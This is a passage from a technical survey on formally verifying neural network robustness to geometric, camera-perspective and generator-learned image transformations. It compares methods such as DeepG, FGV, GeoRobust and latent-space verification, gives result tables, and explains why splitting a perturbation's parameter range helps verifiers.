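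With more samples and a smaller tolerance, the lines approach the tightest possible pair. But a band between two straight lines still leaves gaps around a curve, and each pixel may take any value in its band regardless of the others. The region therefore contains images that no rotation produces, so a counterexample may be spurious. The neural network verifier adds further approximations.

Balunović and colleagues compared these bounds with interval bounds, which give each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum over each piece of the parameter range. Both methods used the same pieces and had roughly equal time. The researchers then used DeepPoly to try to prove robustness for 100 images per task, excluding those the network already misclassified. The networks had 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and 45,216 for CIFAR-10.

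| Data | Transformation | Interval bounds | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation within ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift within ±2 pixels on both axes | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling within ±20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation within ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation within ±2° and shear within ±2% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

They also built a stronger baseline that bounds each addition and multiplication with linear expressions, much as a perturbation layer would. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this baseline proved 14% of images robust, while DeepG proved 90%. For scaling within 4%, the baseline proved 23% and DeepG 75%. These results support bounding the transformation as a whole when it contains products.

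The fit does not need many samples. For small rotations combined with scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 gave proofs for 96.5% of images, and computing the bounds took 1.2 seconds. Ten thousand samples and a far smaller tolerance raised the rate to 98.2%, but the bounds took 46 seconds.

The training method had a larger effect. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, DeepG proved 12% of images robust on an ordinarily trained network and 46.5% on one trained with randomly shifted digits. Adding adversarial training, which uses pixel noise chosen to cause errors, to the shifted digits raised this to 77%. Accuracy was about 99% in all three cases. Adversarial training probably helps because the verifier represents shifts as a band around each pixel's value, which resembles noise.

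DeepG also worked on a CIFAR-10 residual network with 312,000 neurons, where it proved 91.1% of images robust to rotations within 2 degrees, compared with 1.3% using interval bounds. Verification took nearly nine minutes per image, of which computing the bounds took only about 25 seconds.

### Several lines for each pixel

A single line can't follow a curve that bends sharply. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side of the curve. At each parameter value, the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines.

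The method takes the same inputs as DeepG, plus the number of lines. It divides the parameter range into sections and fits one line to the samples in each. Every line must also stay on the correct side of all samples outside its section, since otherwise the maximum of the lower lines could cross the curve. The method then uses Lipschitz optimisation to shift the combined bound until it is valid. In the experiments, each bound had two lines.

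For the white pixel that fades as the image turns, two lower lines can follow the sagging curve closely. The upper bound can't be tighter than the straight line between the curve's ends, because the region must stay convex. Even with unlimited lines, the bounds only approach the smallest convex shape around each pixel's curve. If the curve rises and falls repeatedly, that shape still contains a lot of empty space.

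Splitting the range and verifying each piece also tightens the bounds, but it requires a separate verifier run for each piece, while the piecewise method needs only one. The piecewise method does, however, require a verifier that accepts several constraints per pixel. Batten and colleagues used a version of Venus based on mixed-integer programming.

The experiments used 50 MNIST images with a limit of 30 minutes per query. On a small convolutional network, piecewise bounds increased the share of images proved robust to 10-degree rotations from 20% to 48%, and to shifts of 0.15 from 0% to 32%. On a six-layer fully connected network, neither kind of bound proved more than 2% of images robust to any of the transformations.

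Their counts of "falsified" images include some that are robust. For shearing on a two-layer network, the linear bounds proved 20% of the 50 images robust and marked 80% as falsified, while the piecewise bounds proved 26% and marked 74%, with no timeouts in either case. The piecewise bounds therefore proved at least three images robust that the linear bounds had marked as falsified. The counterexamples for those images were spurious, and others in the table may be too.

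On DeepG's CIFAR-10 task, rotation with shear, Batten and colleagues raised the share of images verified from 54.2% to 66.0%. Most of the gain came from the Venus verifier, with which their linear bounds alone reached 65.0%. They had split the task into four small pieces in which the curves are nearly straight, so extra lines add little.

### Fast intervals and networks trained to suit them

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses looser bounds that are fast enough to compute thousands of times. Its Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) takes a batch of images and a range of parameters, cuts the range into many small pieces, and returns interval bounds on the network's outputs for each piece.

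FGV is fast because it handles the geometry separately from the image. The transformation and the image size alone determine which input locations contribute to each output pixel, and with what weights. FGV therefore computes intervals for these weights once on a GPU and reuses them for every image. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, so it stores only the nonzero ones. For each image, it multiplies the weight intervals by the pixel values and passes the resulting intervals through the network.

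FGV compensates for loose interval bounds partly by dividing the parameter range into small pieces, but mainly through training. At each training step, Yang and colleagues pick a random parameter value, such as an angle, and a narrow interval around it. The loss combines the network's ordinary error at that value with the worst error that the interval bounds allow. Over many steps, the network learns weights for which these crude bounds are good enough.

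The next table compares this combination with DeepG applied to adversarially trained networks. The percentages are out of all test images, including those the network misclassifies, so DeepG's figure for CIFAR-10 rotation is 65% rather than 87.8%. Yang and colleagues checked 10,000 images per task, while the DeepG results cover 100.

| Data | Transformation | DeepG | Certified training with FGV | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, FGV |
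|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 86.0% | 94.2% | 19.1 | 0.00045 |
| MNIST | Shift ±2 pixels on both axes | 77.0% | 89.8% | 368 | 0.009 |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 34.0% | 92.6% | 155 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 65.0% | 63.2% | 78.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 39.0% | 51.0% | 18.9 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 43.0% | 42.3% | 163 | 2.7 |

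The table shows that loose bounds can match or beat precise ones if the network can be retrained. It doesn't show that interval bounds are themselves better, because the networks differ as well as the verifiers. Precision still matters for a network already in use.

Yang and colleagues bounded the steering angle that a network predicts from a road image when the image is rotated by up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the bounds allowed any angle from −90 to 90 degrees, so they gave no information. With certified training, the bounds averaged 5.4 degrees wide, and the mean error on unrotated images fell from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees. Adding dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, gave an even lower error of 4.9 degrees but useless bounds.

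Certified training gives worse results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs that is harder to classify than CIFAR-10. The larger of two networks classified 32.2% of images correctly and was provably robust to rotations within 5 degrees on 17.4%.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG, which computes the same kind of bounds as DeepG up to 526 times faster. They proved that the best-fitting line always touches at least one sample, so the program can use a formula to compute the best slope through each sample and keep the best result, without a linear programming solver. It also replaces the step-by-step search for the largest violation with a fixed mesh of intervals, and both changes suit GPUs.

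Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA obtained proofs on Tiny ImageNet for networks without special geometric training. They also warn that the number of pieces strongly affects every method's precision, so published comparisons can depend on that number as much as on the bounds.

### Any small, smooth displacement

All these methods need a specified transformation, such as rotation. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader et al., 2021) instead lets each pixel take its value from its own displaced location. No pixel's displacement may exceed $\delta$, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most $\gamma$ along either axis. A small $\gamma$ keeps the distortion smooth, and $\gamma = 0$ allows only uniform shifts.

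With no limit on $\gamma$, each pixel moves independently. For a greyscale image, the possible results then fill a box exactly, since any combination of values within the pixels' ranges comes from some set of displacements. The method needs only each pixel's minimum and maximum. Within one grid square, $A + Bv + Cw + Dvw$ always reaches its extremes on the boundary of the allowed region. If $\delta$ limits horizontal and vertical movement separately, this boundary consists of horizontal and vertical lines. The formula is linear along each line because either $v$ or $w$ is constant, so checking the corners is enough. In a colour image the three channels share each displacement, so the box is slightly too large.

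The smoothness limit creates relations between neighbours that a box cannot express. Ruoss and colleagues add linear bounds on each pixel in terms of its own displacement, then add the limits on neighbouring displacements to the verifier's constraints. In their two-pixel example, the proof succeeds if

$$0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v > 0,$$

where $v$ and $w$ are now the two pixels' horizontal displacements, each between −0.5 and 0.5. If they vary independently, the expression can fall to −0.125, at $w = -0.5$ and $v = 0.5$. If they may differ by at most 0.25, its minimum is 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

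On a small adversarially trained MNIST network with $\delta = 0.4$ pixels, DeepPoly proved 6% of 100 images robust to arbitrary displacements and 77% when $\gamma$ was 0.001. A mixed-integer solver given five minutes per image proved 89% and 99% respectively. When $\gamma$ is 0.001, neighbouring pixels move almost identically, so the 77% and 99% rates apply to distortions that are locally close to uniform shifts. On CIFAR-10, a network with provably robust training went from 38% to 69% with the solver.

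These proofs cover many distortions at once, but only small ones, with $\delta$ between 0.3 and 0.5 pixels in the main experiments. A 10-degree rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by nearly four pixels, so Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for rotation. The distance pixels move is the main obstacle, because neighbouring displacements differ by only about 0.17 pixels at this angle. Ruoss and colleagues also say that a singularity at the centre of rotation requires a large $\gamma$, but the displacement is zero at the centre and grows evenly outward.

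### Searching the parameters of large classifiers

Because these transformations have only a few parameters, one can also search the parameters directly and treat the network as a black box. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) do this with a program called GeoRobust. For each combination of rotation, shift and scale, it computes the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. A negative margin means the network has made an error.

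GeoRobust starts by evaluating the margin at the centre of the whole parameter box. It then repeatedly divides boxes into thirds and evaluates the new centres, favouring boxes that are large or have low margins. Because it keeps returning to the largest boxes, it eventually explores the whole parameter box. The approach comes from DIRECT, a 1993 optimisation algorithm.

If the margin is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ over a search space with $n$ parameters, the gap between the lowest margin found and the true minimum after $T$ iterations is less than

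$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

Wang and colleagues proved that the geometric transformations are Lipschitz continuous and assumed that the networks are too. The theorem guarantees that the search will eventually come as close to the worst case as desired. Proving how close it has come when the program stops would require a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $K$, which GeoRobust does not compute.

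It uses the steepest slope observed between evaluated points instead. It estimates the minimum margin by multiplying that slope by the size of the current best box and subtracting the product from the lowest margin found. If the estimate is positive, it counts the image as verified. This can verify an image that the network misclassifies at some angles. For example, if the margin is 1 at 0 degrees and at 6.7 degrees either way, the observed slope is zero and the estimated minimum is 1, even if the network fails at 3 degrees. More evaluations make such a mistake less likely but do not rule it out. DeepG also relies on a slope limit, but derives it from the transformation's formula, so its bounds hold between the samples.

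GeoRobust's counterexamples, however, are always genuine, because each is a transformed image that the network misclassified. Its results on large ImageNet classifiers are most useful when read as counterexamples. The table covers combinations of rotations within 20 degrees, shifts within 22.4 pixels and scaling within 10%. ViT, Swin and BEiT are vision transformers.

| Network | Correct on original images | Still correct after the search | Counted as verified |
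|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ViT, large | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| BEiT, large | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The middle column of results gives a firm upper limit on each network's robust share, and the last column gives an estimate. Even the best network therefore fails under some permitted transformation on at least a fifth of the images. Wang and colleagues found that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, although Swin has over three times as many parameters as ResNet50 and did worse.

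With ResNet50, the search averaged between 2.4 and 4.5 seconds per image, depending on the number of parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a single parameter, the share of images it counted as verified matched the share for which a dense grid search found no failures. This suggests the estimates are often good, although a grid search can miss narrow failures too.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a picture is different from turning the camera that took it. When a camera moves, nearer parts of the scene shift further, and objects can hide one another. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, handle the case of flat surfaces such as road signs, road markings and runways. Two views of the same plane are related by a homography, which sends the point $(u_0, v_0)$ to

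$$u = \frac{H_{11}u_0 + H_{12}v_0 + H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0 + H_{32}v_0 + H_{33}}, \qquad v = \frac{H_{21}u_0 + H_{22}v_0 + H_{23}}{H_{31}u_0 + H_{32}v_0 + H_{33}}.$$

The nine numbers $H_{ij}$ depend on the camera's position and angle. The denominator is always 1 in a rotation or shear, but here it varies across the image, which produces perspective.

Turning a camera sideways moves different parts of the image by different amounts, so no single shift or rotation of the image reproduces the effect. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels turns by 5 degrees. The output pixel at the centre takes its value from a point 8.7 columns to its right. A pixel 50 columns right of the centre and 10 rows above it takes its value from a point 11.4 columns further right and half a row further up. A pixel 50 columns left of the centre and 10 rows above it takes its value from a point 10.5 columns to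 its right and 0.4 rows down.

Durand and colleagues compute each pixel's value from the six numbers that describe the camera's movement, then fit piecewise linear bounds with the method of Batten and colleagues. The new difficulty is that this calculation has a denominator. If it reached zero within the range, the slope would be unbounded and Lipschitz optimisation would fail, so the method has to account for this when bounding the slope. Their implementation ran up to 89% faster than the earlier one and gave bounds up to 7% tighter. It found systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective in networks from the verification competitions, and vulnerabilities in a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible.

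The proofs assume a known lens, a flat scene, and nothing between the camera and the surface. If the camera only turns in place, the formula holds for any scene, because turning does not change which objects block others from view. The method does not cover a camera that travels past parked cars.

When a scene has depth, calculating how camera movement changes the image requires a model of the scene. According to Ladner and colleagues, the MetaRoom benchmark covers very small camera movements and uses a dense cloud of measured 3D points to find the range of values each pixel can take. The images are only 32 by 56 pixels, and the networks have four or six layers.

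Other recent work extends geometric verification to systems that act on camera images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) lets several objects in one image undergo different transformations, as when two vehicles move separately across a camera's view. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers networks that control a robot from images taken by a camera that can rotate by up to 1 degree about each of three axes and move by up to 1 mm along each. The rotation range is thousands of times as large as MetaRoom's and the movement range is a hundred times as large, but the guarantee is statistical. It rests on randomly drawn camera positions and does not cover every position in the range.

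## Transformations learned from data

A homography describes how a flat road sign looks from a new angle, but no comparable formula describes snow settling on the sign, and changes in daylight or handwriting style are just as hard to write down. A generative model can learn such a change from enough examples, and a verifier can then use the model as a perturbation layer. The resulting proof covers the images the model can produce, which may differ from those a camera would record.

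### A generator in front of the classifier

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs consisting of an image and an altered version of it. An encoder network compresses each pair into eight latent numbers, and a generator network learns to rebuild the altered image from the original and those numbers. A third network, the prior, receives only the original $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each latent number. These values describe the alterations typical for that image.

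The encoder has no role after training. With $G$ as the generator and $N$ as the classifier, the query asks whether

$$N\big(G(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x))\big)$$

is the correct class for every $z$ with $\|z\| \le \delta$. This follows the general reduction, since $x$ is fixed and the verifier searches only the eight numbers in $z$. However, $z = 0$ now produces a typical alteration instead of the original image. Wu and colleagues trained their shear generator on digits sheared by 0.2 to 1, so a small region around $z = 0$ contains moderately sheared digits and may not contain the upright one.

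The radius $\delta$ is measured in standard deviations, so the tested regions are smaller than they look. Eight latent numbers drawn at random from the prior would all fall within $\delta = 0.5$ about once in 2,000 draws, and within $\delta = 0.1$ less than twice in a billion. But the generator may ignore most of the eight, because a shear has only one strength. If only one number matters, it would fall within these radii in 38% and 8% of draws. A reader therefore can't tell from $\delta$ alone how much of the range of shears a proof covers.

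### Why sigmoid outputs loosen the bounds

Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids, which squeeze each pixel into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\rho(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}.$$

An MNIST generator has 784 output sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072. A verifier bounds each sigmoid above and below with straight lines, as it does for an unstable ReLU. If the sigmoid's input $v$ can range from −6 to 6, any straight line that stays above the curve must reach at least 0.44 at $v = -2$, where the sigmoid is only 0.12. The bounds therefore admit images in which that pixel is far brighter than the generator would make it.

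Neuron splitting removes this error for a ReLU but not for a sigmoid, because a sigmoid is curved everywhere and no finite number of cases makes it linear. The verifiers available to Wu and colleagues computed their linear bounds once and could not improve them if the proof failed.

Their solution adds detail only where a proof fails without it. The verifier Marabou first handles the ReLUs exactly and the sigmoids through their straight-line bounds. A proof at this stage also holds for the actual network. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the algorithm compares each sigmoid's output in the counterexample with its true value. If they all match, the counterexample is real.

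Suppose instead that the counterexample gives a pixel the value 0.4 at $v = -2$. The algorithm then adds an upper bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve at $(-2, 0.12)$. The left segment can start on the curve at −6, and the right one rises steeply enough to stay above the curve up to 6. This excludes the false value, and Marabou runs again. The first round adds at most 30 such bounds, and the limit doubles each round. Wu and colleagues proved that two segments are always enough to exclude a false value, but they give no limit on the number of rounds a proof may need.

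Each method was evaluated by the largest $\delta$ it could prove, averaged over 100 images, for shear on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10. On one MNIST pair of networks, bound propagation alone reached 0.104, splitting the ReLUs to treat them exactly raised this to 0.139, and refining the sigmoid bounds raised it to 0.157. Across all ten pairs, splitting the ReLUs added 25% to 41% and refining the sigmoid bounds added 5% to 13%. On these small networks, the sigmoid bounds limited the provable $\delta$, but less than the ReLUs did.

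### What Wu and colleagues could prove

The networks were very small by current standards. The MNIST generators had one hidden layer of 200 or 400 ReLUs, and the largest MNIST classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Each row of the table gives the number of proofs for 100 correctly classified images, with a limit of 20 minutes per query.

| Data | Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
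|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The number of proofs falls fastest for changes that move pixels, but the rows are not strictly comparable. Each generator has its own $\sigma(x)$, so the same $\delta$ may allow a slight blur and a large shear. The queries without a proof include timeouts, so 4 proofs for shear at $\delta = 0.2$ do not mean that the classifier fails on the other 96 images.

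Image-processing code produced all these alterations, including the fog, despite the paper's title. Most have formulas, and brightness and contrast need only one linear layer. The experiments show that a verifier can handle a learned perturbation layer, but they do not test the method's motivating case, where the training pairs are photographs of the same scene in different weather. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may be costly to collect.

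They also compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier against shear. Two of them, invariant risk minimisation and adversarial training on pixel noise, gave nearly the same accuracy on generated digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. But at $\delta = 0.1$, the verifier proved 37.0% of images robust for the first and 73.8% for the second. Training on the learned shears did best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of images proved robust. Average accuracy was thus a poor guide to the proof rate, though some of the difference may arise because some networks are harder to verify.

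### The competition benchmark

The shear task became a competition benchmark, dist_shift_2023, which was still in use at VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe a single network with 792 inputs that combines a generator and an MNIST classifier. Each query fixes the 784 inputs that hold the original digit's pixels and varies the other eight, the latent numbers, around the prior's mean. Because the pixels are inputs, one network file serves all 72 queries, whereas the bias-field benchmark needed a new network for every image.

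In 2026, six tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, CORA and n2v) solved all 72 queries, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8. The benchmark therefore no longer separates the leading verifiers, and sigmoids at the end of a small generator are no longer much of an obstacle. Most of the queries don't need branch and bound, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without splitting, solved 61.

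### Paths between two images

Wu and colleagues search a region around one latent point, while Mirman, Hägele and colleagues follow a line between two in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). Their verifier, GenProve, was called ApproxLine in an earlier version of the paper, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), which illustrates the method with photographs of faces. An encoder turns a photograph and its mirror image into two latent points, and a decoder turns the points between them into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The property to verify is that a classifier's prediction of an attribute such as baldness stays the same along the whole line.

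Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem implies that a single pass with linear bounds would also have to prove the average of the two end images safe, even though that average is a meaningless overlay of the two. GenProve avoids this by tracking the path between the images. Each ReLU switches on or off at most once along a straight segment. Cutting the segment at those points leaves pieces on which the layer is linear, so the output is a chain of straight segments.

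Propagating every segment is exact, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, and better decoders tend to produce more. GenProve therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes and keeps the long segments exact. In the paper's two-pixel example, a ReLU layer turns a chain of four segments into a chain of six. A box then replaces the first five, which together represent 60% of the latent path.

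GenProve records the share of the path that each piece covers, so it can also prove bounds on the fraction of the path that is classified correctly. In the example, everything in the box receives the right class and the remaining segment contains an error, so the classifier is right on at least 60% of the path. The bound is guaranteed and involves no sampling, but the percentage refers to positions on the latent line, not to how often a camera would see each angle.

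Complete proofs were harder to obtain. According to *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023), Mirman and colleagues fully verified 23.8% of their queries on a network with 64,000 activations.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio identify the decoder as the bottleneck, because the verifier has to pass the whole latent region through it before reaching the classifier. To avoid this, they split the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and later layers, which turn the features into a class. They add an invertible network, the encoding head, which maps the features to an equal number of latent variables. The verifier can then run a latent region backwards through the encoding head to get a region of features, and run that region forwards through the later layers. A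 decoder is still needed for training and for displaying counterexamples, but not for the proof.

The table compares this approach with conventional decoders on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier predicts gender from 64-by-64 images, and each of the 100 queries covers the path from a portrait to its mirror image. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values mean a closer match.

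| Network that supplies the region | Activations in the proof | Proved | Violated | Undecided | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 219 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 107 |
| ResNet18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 90 |
| Encoding head, 32 latent numbers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 114 |
| Encoding head, 392 latent numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 102 |

The decoder that produced the most realistic images yielded no proofs. The encoding head avoids this trade-off between realism and provability, and proofs took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds on average. The method also proved 92% to 96% of queries for ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers of faces, road signs and rendered 3D objects.

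These proofs concern a different property, however. They guarantee the right class for any image whose features encode into the latent region, but the classifier's early layers help determine which images those are. If turning a head slightly makes the features jump erratically, a conventional query could expose this as a counterexample. Here the turned head may encode to a point outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply.

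Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that one can regard the early layers and the encoding head together as an independent encoder, which makes the approach equivalent to the conventional one. This argument supports the logic of the proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the region contains the intended views. Their results suggest that being slightly off the path matters, because they verified fewer than 10% of queries when all 32 latent numbers could vary by 0.01 around an image's encoding.

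*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses a related design in which the classifier and the generator share an encoder. The verifier bounds only the layers after the shared latent code, so the same question about coverage applies.

### Larger generators

Two other benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 contain generators. In LinearizeNN, a generator produces an image of the view from a taxiing aircraft, and a controller uses the image to steer. The four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables for the surroundings. The network has about 203,000 parameters, and nine tools solved all 60 queries.

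The cGAN benchmark is much larger, with networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of them vision transformers. The generator takes a distance and four other numbers that control the scene, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must determine whether the estimate stays close to the distance specified. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 queries, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Having only five inputs evidently keeps the search manageable even when the generator is large, though the images are only 32 or 64 pixels a side, far from photographic quality.

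*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the same approach to driving. It joins a decoder to a steering network and verifies convex regions of the latent space, one for each set of similar images.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) instead trains the generator for verification. Each training step picks two latent points and a third between them, and penalises the generator if the image from the third point strays from the shortest path between the images from the other two. This makes the latent space easier to analyse, but a smooth path can still leave out real variations.

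### Whether the generator matches reality

A poor generator can make a classifier easier to verify, because if changing the latent variables barely changes the generated image, almost any classifier will pass. Hanspal and Lomuscio give this as a reason to distrust proofs that use a decoder, since a classifier will appear robust to any variation the decoder can't produce.

Wu and colleagues rely partly on a theoretical result by Wong and Kolter. It states that if training succeeds well enough, then for a real pair of images there is, with high probability, a latent point within some radius $\alpha$ whose generated image lies within a distance $\beta$ of the real altered image. This leaves two gaps in the guarantee for real images. First, the tested values of $\delta$ may be smaller than $\alpha$. Second, even if $\delta$ is large enough, the real image is only near a generated one, so a classifier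 could pass the query and still fail on the real image. Closing the second gap would require a proof that also allows pixel changes of size $\beta$ around every generated image. Wu and colleagues also concede that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

The opposite error, generating images that could never occur, is easier to detect because it shows up in counterexamples. Wu and colleagues recommend inspecting these to decide whether the problem lies in the classifier or the generator. With an encoding head, a counterexample is a latent point, and the full classifier may not misclassify the decoded image. It misclassified only 34% of the decoded counterexamples on CelebA and 85% on road signs. A short local search from each point raised these rates to 100% and 92%.

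Wu and colleagues show grids of generated samples as evidence of quality. Readers can spot absurd images in these grids but can't tell whether any images are missing. FID has a similar limit, because it measures realism across a whole collection, not whether one portrait's region contains the right views of that person. Hanspal and Lomuscio also test coverage more directly by creating images at intermediate poses, encoding them, and measuring how far they fall from the path that the proof covers. For most queries, the distances were small compared with those in an untrained latent space, but they were not zero.

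The cGAN benchmark goes further by proving that the generator places the vehicle at the requested distance. But the network that estimates this distance was trained alongside the generator, so the two may share errors.

A stronger test would use real altered images held out from training. For each one, a search could find the closest image in the verified region and measure the remaining difference. Shear and blur would be good first cases, because the exact altered image is available at every strength. For snow or dusk, the test would need photographs of the same scene in both conditions, and it could cover only the conditions that had been photographed.

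## How verifiers search a space of few parameters

A query about a blur or an echo has one unknown, the strength $z$. The verifier can work through the range of $z$ from one end to the other, splitting it wherever the bounds are too loose for a proof.

### A search that needs one split

Take a signal with two elements, both 0. At strength $z$ between 0 and 1, a disturbance turns it into $[3z, 2z]$. The classifier has two hidden neurons, and the predicted class leads the other class by

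$$s(z) = 0.2 + \text{ReLU}(3z - 1) - \text{ReLU}(2z - 1).$$

The prediction holds wherever $s(z)$ is positive.

The verifier first bounds $s$ over the whole range. The value entering the first ReLU runs from −1 to 2, and the value entering the second from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. To get a lower bound on $s$, the verifier replaces the first ReLU with a line below it, $a(3z-1)$, where it can choose any slope $a$ from 0 to 1. It replaces the second with the line above it, which works out to $z$. This gives

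$$s(z) \ge 0.2 + a(3z - 1) - z.$$

The best choice is $a = 1/3$, which makes the right-hand side −0.13 at every strength, but that is not enough for a proof. The verifier can also run the network at a few strengths to look for a counterexample, but none exists because $s$ never drops below 0.2.

It therefore cuts the range at 0.5 and bounds each half:

- From 0 to 0.5, the second ReLU always outputs 0. The first is still unstable, but its output cannot be negative, so $s(z) \ge 0.2$.
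- From 0.5 to 1, both ReLUs pass their values through unchanged. The lead is exactly $0.2 + z$, which is at least 0.7.

Both bounds are positive, so the prediction holds at every strength.

If one half had failed, the verifier would have split only that half again. Ten halvings around a single difficult strength therefore narrow it down to 1/1,024 of the range and leave 11 pieces to check instead of 1,024. Queries are harder when the lead stays close to zero over a long stretch of the range, because the error in the bounds has to be smaller than the lead on every piece.

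### Why one cut tightens every bound

The box around these signals contains [0, 2], a spurious counterexample where the lead is −0.8. Halving the range of the first element doesn't remove it, since [0, 2] is still in the lower half. Halving the range of $z$ halves both elements' ranges together, so neither piece contains [0, 2].

The effect is much larger with more elements. When a filter acts on a CIFAR-10 photograph, cutting the range of $z$ in half halves the ranges of all 3,072 pixel values, while one cut through a box of pixel values halves the range of only one of them.

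Cutting the range of $z$ also stabilises neurons. For a filter, the input to each ReLU in the first hidden layer varies linearly with $z$, so it crosses zero at most once unless it is zero throughout. If the verifier cuts the range into ten pieces, each of these neurons is unstable in at most one of them. Inputs to ReLUs in deeper layers can cross zero several times because they bend wherever an earlier ReLU switches, but a short piece still tends to contain few crossings.

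Where a neuron remains unstable, the error is smaller. The upper line exceeds the ReLU by at most a quarter of the width of the ReLU's input range, so in the first layer each halving of $z$ also halves this limit.

### Input splitting against neuron splitting

Neuron splitting would also prove the small example. But in a network with tens of thousands of neurons, each neuron split removes the approximation at only one ReLU, while splitting the domain of $z$ tightens the bounds throughout the network.

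*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* ran α,β-CROWN on the same queries with each kind of splitting, so the two can be compared directly. NeuralSAT chose between them automatically. The table gives the percentage of queries solved, including those that ended in a counterexample. The figures come from a chart that appears to round down, so some are a percentage point lower than the exact counts imply.

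| Perturbation | α,β-CROWN, input splitting | α,β-CROWN, neuron splitting | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 95 | 39 | 93 |
| Echo | 90 | 20 | 89 |
| High-pass filter | 95 | 34 | 92 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 77 | 65 | 96 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 81 | 70 | 95 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 77 | 67 | 96 |
| Linear warp | 47 | 41 | 61 |
| Sinusoidal warp | 25 | 23 | 38 |
| Gaussian warp | 29 | 27 | 45 |

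On the speech and heart recordings, switching to input splitting raised the share of filter queries solved from 20–39% to 90–95%. This is strong evidence for input splitting, since the verifier, the networks and the time limit stayed the same.

The gain on photographs was only 10 to 12 points. Counterexamples may account for part of the difference, because a verifier can often find one without splitting, by running the network at a few perturbation strengths. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 28% of the image queries, compared with 16% of the audio and heart queries. NeuralSAT's lead on photographs is harder to explain, since Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first in general competition in 2026 and NeuralSAT fourth. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* does not report how often NeuralSAT used each kind of splitting, so NeuralSAT's results don't show which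 kind suits the image networks.

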